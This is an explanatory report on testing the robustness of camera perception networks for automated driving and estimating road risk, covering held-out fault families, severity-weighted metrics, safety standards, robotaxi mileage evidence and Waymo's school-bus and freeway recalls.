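Hendrycks and Dietterich's warning about training on the test corruptions also applies to the 2023 traffic-sign study. The test signs were new, but the 15 crack pictures and 36 dirt pictures were the same ones the networks had trained on. A network could have learned to ignore those patterns without learning to cope with cracks or dirt in general. Testing with new crack pictures would rule this out, but would not show how the network handles a fault that nobody simulated.

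Leaving individual types of fault out of training is often not enough to test robustness to new faults, because similar faults remain in the training set. *BIRD* (2025) describes training on 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and testing on four others, one each from the noise, blur, weather and digital groups. The training set contained other corruptions from all four groups. For example, it included four kinds of blur besides the Gaussian blur used in testing.

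A stricter design holds out whole families of faults with similar effects on the image. One family might contain everything that covers part of the view, such as dirt, cracks, ice and raindrops. Others might contain loss of sharpness, changes of light and colour, and disturbances of single pixels. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Set one family aside for the final test and another for choosing the severities and the mix of faults.
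2. Train the network on the remaining families.
3. Test it on the family reserved for the final test, using road scenes that were not in training either.
4. Repeat the procedure until every family has served as the final test.

Mintun and colleagues recommend this kind of separation between dissimilar alterations, because a benchmark with 15 corruptions is a very small sample of possible corruptions, however many images it contains. Their distance measure can also show when a network represents two families of alterations similarly even though they look different to people.

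To interpret the result, the tester needs two more networks with the same number of training updates, one trained on clean images only and one trained on all families. The share of the possible gain that transfers is

transfer = (held-out score − clean-trained score) / (fully trained score − clean-trained score)

Suppose the clean-trained network detects 60% of pedestrians through a cracked lens, the network trained on every family except obstructions detects 66%, and the fully trained network detects 90%. Transfer is then 6/30, or 20%. A test of the fully trained network alone would have shown only the 90%. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with the noise left out of training, transfer was at most about 12%, taking chance as the clean-trained score.

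The manufacturer can still train the final network on every fault family. The held-out results then give a rough idea of how that network might handle an unforeseen fault, and the result for the worst family is a more cautious guide than the average. Fault families simulated with the same software may all share the same flaws, so the tester should also hold out some images from physically damaged cameras.

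## How does test evidence become a judgement about safety on the road?

To judge safety on the road, engineers have to combine a network's test scores with facts the tests leave out, such as how often a fault occurs, how long the error lasts and how the car reacts. Suppose a camera fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, a monitor misses a tenth of these faults, and one missed fault in a hundred hurts someone. That gives one harmful event per 100 million hours, but an error in any of the three figures changes the estimate in proportion. Engineers can check such an estimate against driving records only if the events are common enough to appear in them. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to provide strong evidence of fewer injuries than with human drivers, but not to show that they handle every rare situation safely.

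### Scores that reflect danger

Recall and mAP do not take into account how dangerous it is to miss a particular object. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian standing in its lane 28 metres ahead and nine stationary cars 140 metres ahead. A detector that misses only the pedestrian and one that misses only a car both find nine of the ten objects, so both have a recall of 90%. mAP averages over classes, so missing the pedestrian lowers it more, but only because there are fewer pedestrians than cars.

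Testers can weight a score by severity, as Abrecht and colleagues suggest for the training loss:

weighted recall = Σ (wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 if the detector finds object i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the object's weight. One simple choice is w = s / t, where s is the severity of a collision and t is the time the car would take to reach the object. With s = 3 for a pedestrian and 1 for a car, the pedestrian has a weight of 3/2, or 1.5, and each car has a weight of 1/10. Detector A then scores 0.9 / 2.4, or 38%, and detector B scores 2.3 / 2.4, or 96%.

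The score depends on weights that someone has to choose. With s = 6 for pedestrians, detector A would score 23%. The formula also has to cover people who are not yet in the car's path, or a child on the kerb would not count until they stepped into the road. False detections need their own weights, because a box around empty road directly ahead can cause hard braking.

How long an error lasts can matter as much as where it occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view about 28 metres ahead. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector runs at ten frames per second and misses the pedestrian in the first two frames, the car travels an extra 3 metres and can still stop in time. If it misses the pedestrian in the first ten frames, the car travels an extra 14 metres and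 hits the person at about 35 km/h. In a recording of 200 frames, those ten frames lower the recall for this pedestrian by only five percentage points. A safety score could therefore count an object as missed if the detector has not found it by the last moment when the car could stop.

Another approach is to run the planner twice, once with the detector's boxes and once with the true ones, and measure how far the two planned paths differ. An error that leaves the path unchanged does not affect the score. The score therefore accounts for the car's reaction, but it also depends on which planner is used. If the planner would drive too close to a cyclist even with the true boxes, missing the cyclist may not change the path, and the score will not reflect the danger.

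### Three standards and one broken camera

Three standards divide the work of assessing such failures:

| Standard | Subject | Question about a damaged camera |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | How often does the camera fail, and does the car notice? |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that is free of faults | Would the network also fail on similar images from an intact camera, for example in glare? |
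| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Did the developers train and test the network on damaged images? |

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and they consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. Its recommendations include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation.

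A broken camera that feeds a working network belongs in more than one row. If part of the image sensor stops working, the fault itself falls under ISO 26262, and engineers can estimate its frequency and add a check that detects it. They also need to know how the network will react to a half-striped image if the check fails. They can find this out only by testing the network, and these tests fall under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 can also apply, as with the cracked lens, because low sun through a fence could produce similar stripes in an image from an intact camera.

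Dividing the work between teams can leave some camera defects unhandled. The camera team may assume that the network tolerates small defects, while the network team assumes that camera diagnostics will remove damaged images. To prevent this, a manufacturer can make one team responsible for everything from the defect to the car's reaction.

Developers can set out that sequence in a safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. For a damaged lens, the claim might rest on evidence that the damage is rare, that a monitor detects most of it and that the car slows down after a warning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires rigorous justification of safety claims, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. The standard also covers problems specific to DNNs, including their vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

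### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Tests have shown that low sun hides pedestrians from the camera | A new type of vehicle confuses the detector, and nobody has noticed |
| Not hazardous | The detector works in light rain | The detector would correctly ignore a kind of roadside statue that it has never met |

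Developers can make a known hazardous scenario safe by improving the system, or exclude it by narrowing the ODD. Searches and test drives reveal some unknown scenarios. For those that remain unknown, clause 11 of the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk is acceptable, as Abrecht and colleagues explain.

Clause 13 requires developers to keep monitoring the system after release, to check whether their risk estimate was correct and to look for new risks as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained without them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A planner that uses walking speed to predict the rider's motion could then be wrong about where the rider will be a second later.

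A fleet that reports only crashes and hard braking will miss silent faults, and dataset searches can miss them too. Developers could find some of these faults by comparing camera and LiDAR data afterwards, or by inspecting lenses during maintenance and reviewing the recordings made through damaged ones.

### Rating the limits of perception networks

Pavlitska and colleagues argue that existing methods do not systematically assess risks that come from the networks themselves. They propose combining two established procedures. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, deals with accidental harm. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, deals with attackers. The combined procedure has six steps:

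1. Define the system, in this case a camera-based perception module that sends detected objects or a labelled image to the planner.
2. List its functions and the assets that need protection, such as sensor data and perception outputs.
3. Identify accidental hazards and possible attacks.
4. Rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether a driver could prevent the harm). Rate each attack by its impact and feasibility.
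5. Turn the ratings into levels. For hazards, this is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding.
6. Set safety goals and decide how to treat each security risk.

The researchers applied the procedure to five limitations of DNNs. The table gives the hazard they identified for each and the highest risk level from the security analysis:

| Limitation | Hazard | Security risk |
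|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions, and the car collides with them | High |
| Efficiency | The network responds too late for the car to brake or steer | Medium |
| Explainability | Developers cannot validate or debug the network, so failures stay hidden | Medium |
| Plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as false obstacles, cause a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
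| Robustness | An attacker's altered input causes a missed detection or a crash | High |

Combining the procedures makes sense because an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidents. For example, OOD detection could help whether an unfamiliar object is on the road by chance or somebody put it there on purpose.

Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the levels by their own judgement rather than from incident data or the ratings of several experts, and they name this as the main limitation of the analysis. The procedure's robustness hazard covers only inputs that an attacker has designed, so it does not rate camera faults such as dirt or a cracked lens. One of the safety goals is reliable detection in previously unseen scenarios, but the procedure sets no detection rate that a tester could check.

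### A risk estimate for an undetected camera fault

A numerical estimate multiplies the probability of each step towards harm:

harmful events per hour = fault rate × share of faults the monitor misses × share of missed faults that cause harm

With the figures from the beginning, this gives

10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

or one harmful event per 100 million hours. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have three or four such events a year.

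None of the three figures is exact. The ranges in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how uncertainty adds up:

| Factor | Estimate | Possible range | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1 in 100,000 hours | A third of this to three times as much | Repair records and fleet logs |
| Missed by the monitor | 10% | 5% to 20% | Fault injection |
| Harm after a missed fault | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | Simulated driving, staged tests and incidents |

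The estimate ranges from one harmful event in 6 billion hours, with every input at the favourable end of its range, to one in 1.7 million hours, with every input at the unfavourable end. The second rate is about 3,600 times the first. The share of missed faults that cause harm contributes a factor of 100 to this spread, more than the other two inputs combined. This share is the least known input because it depends on what the damage hides, how busy the road is, whether another sensor helps and what the planner does, none of which corruption benchmarks measure directly. The range for the fault rate would also be much wider for faults whose frequency nobody has measured, such as cracked lenses.

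The estimate also changes if engineers confuse the share of faults that cause harm with the share of driving hours in which a fault causes harm. If a crack causes harm in 1% of driving hours and the owner drives for 100 hours before replacing the lens, the probability of at least one harmful event is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the monitor still misses 10% of cracks, a missed crack leads to harm about once every 1.6 million hours.

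Multiplying average values can be wrong even if every average is correct. Suppose one fault in ten occurs in thick fog. The table shows how the monitor and the car perform in fog and in other weather:

| | In fog | Other weather | Average over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 10% | 90% | – |
| Missed by the monitor | 91% | 1% | 10% |
| Harm if missed | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

The averages match the original estimate, which implies harm after 0.1% of faults. But fog makes both a missed fault and a collision more likely, so the true share is

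0.1 × 0.91 × 0.091 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.83%

The car therefore has a harmful event once in 12 million hours, about eight times as often as originally estimated. A tester who studied the monitor in one experiment and driving in another would not notice the difference. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to measure harm in the cases the monitor missed, or calculate the risk separately for each condition and add the results.

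### What robotaxi mileage supports

The mileage argument avoids estimating each factor by counting what happens on the road. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the rule of three limits its death rate to about 3/n at 95% confidence. Taking a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average, the distance required is

n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

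This test is hard to pass even for a fleet that is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

Waymo reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026, almost the required 275 million. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and the company's announcement doesn't give the number of fatal crashes. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026.

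The evidence on serious injuries is also strong. Over about 221 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%. This implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 7.8 crashes, or 16% of the human figure.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, also favoured Waymo. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

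These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped. The results also describe a whole system in a professionally maintained fleet, not the camera network alone.

A good overall record also cannot rule out a rare camera problem. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. At the fault rate in the earlier estimate, about 135 camera faults would occur in that time, and the monitor would miss 13 or 14 of them. The expected number of harmful events would be 0.135, which gives an 87% chance of seeing none. Even if the risk were ten times higher, the chance of seeing none would be 26%.

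### Miles driven by older software

A fleet's total also combines miles from different software versions. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles, or 3.8 million a week. At that pace, a single version would need about 72 weeks to reach 275 million miles, but Waymo updates its software much more often than that.

A failure with school buses shows why the software version matters. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that displays flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and the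 system then sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before this release. The earlier software had not shown the behaviour, so those miles gave no direct evidence about this failure. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo replaced it between 5 and 17 November. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for the fleet in October, cars running the new version drove roughly 18 million miles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, or about one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive would have had about a 50% chance of producing no citations.

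Miles driven before an update may still be useful evidence, because much of the system may stay the same. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and simulated scenes, then examine every case where they behave differently. But this comparison would have revealed the school-bus problem only if the test scenes included a stopped school bus and continued long enough for the car to drive on.

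### A school-bus recall that may not have worked

Waymo detected the problem through field monitoring. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November every affected car had new software that prioritised staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of its way. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

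On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

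By then, Waymo had a description of the situation, recordings of it and a specific software change, yet its cars kept passing stopped buses. NHTSA still has to determine why, and the cause may not be perception. The original defect was in how the system predicted and responded to other vehicles, so a better detector would not necessarily have prevented it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident, in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car with no one inside stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The query may mean that the car's perception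 was uncertain about the bus or its signals, but the car drove on after a person gave a wrong answer.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. To show at 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation.

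Other Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved more than detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones, possibly because the system put avoiding other hazards first or because it failed to recognise the zone. Only the second cause is clearly a perception error.

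According to NHTSA, Waymo began installing a fix for the construction-zone problem on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and issued another recall for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. It was still working on the remedy in late November.
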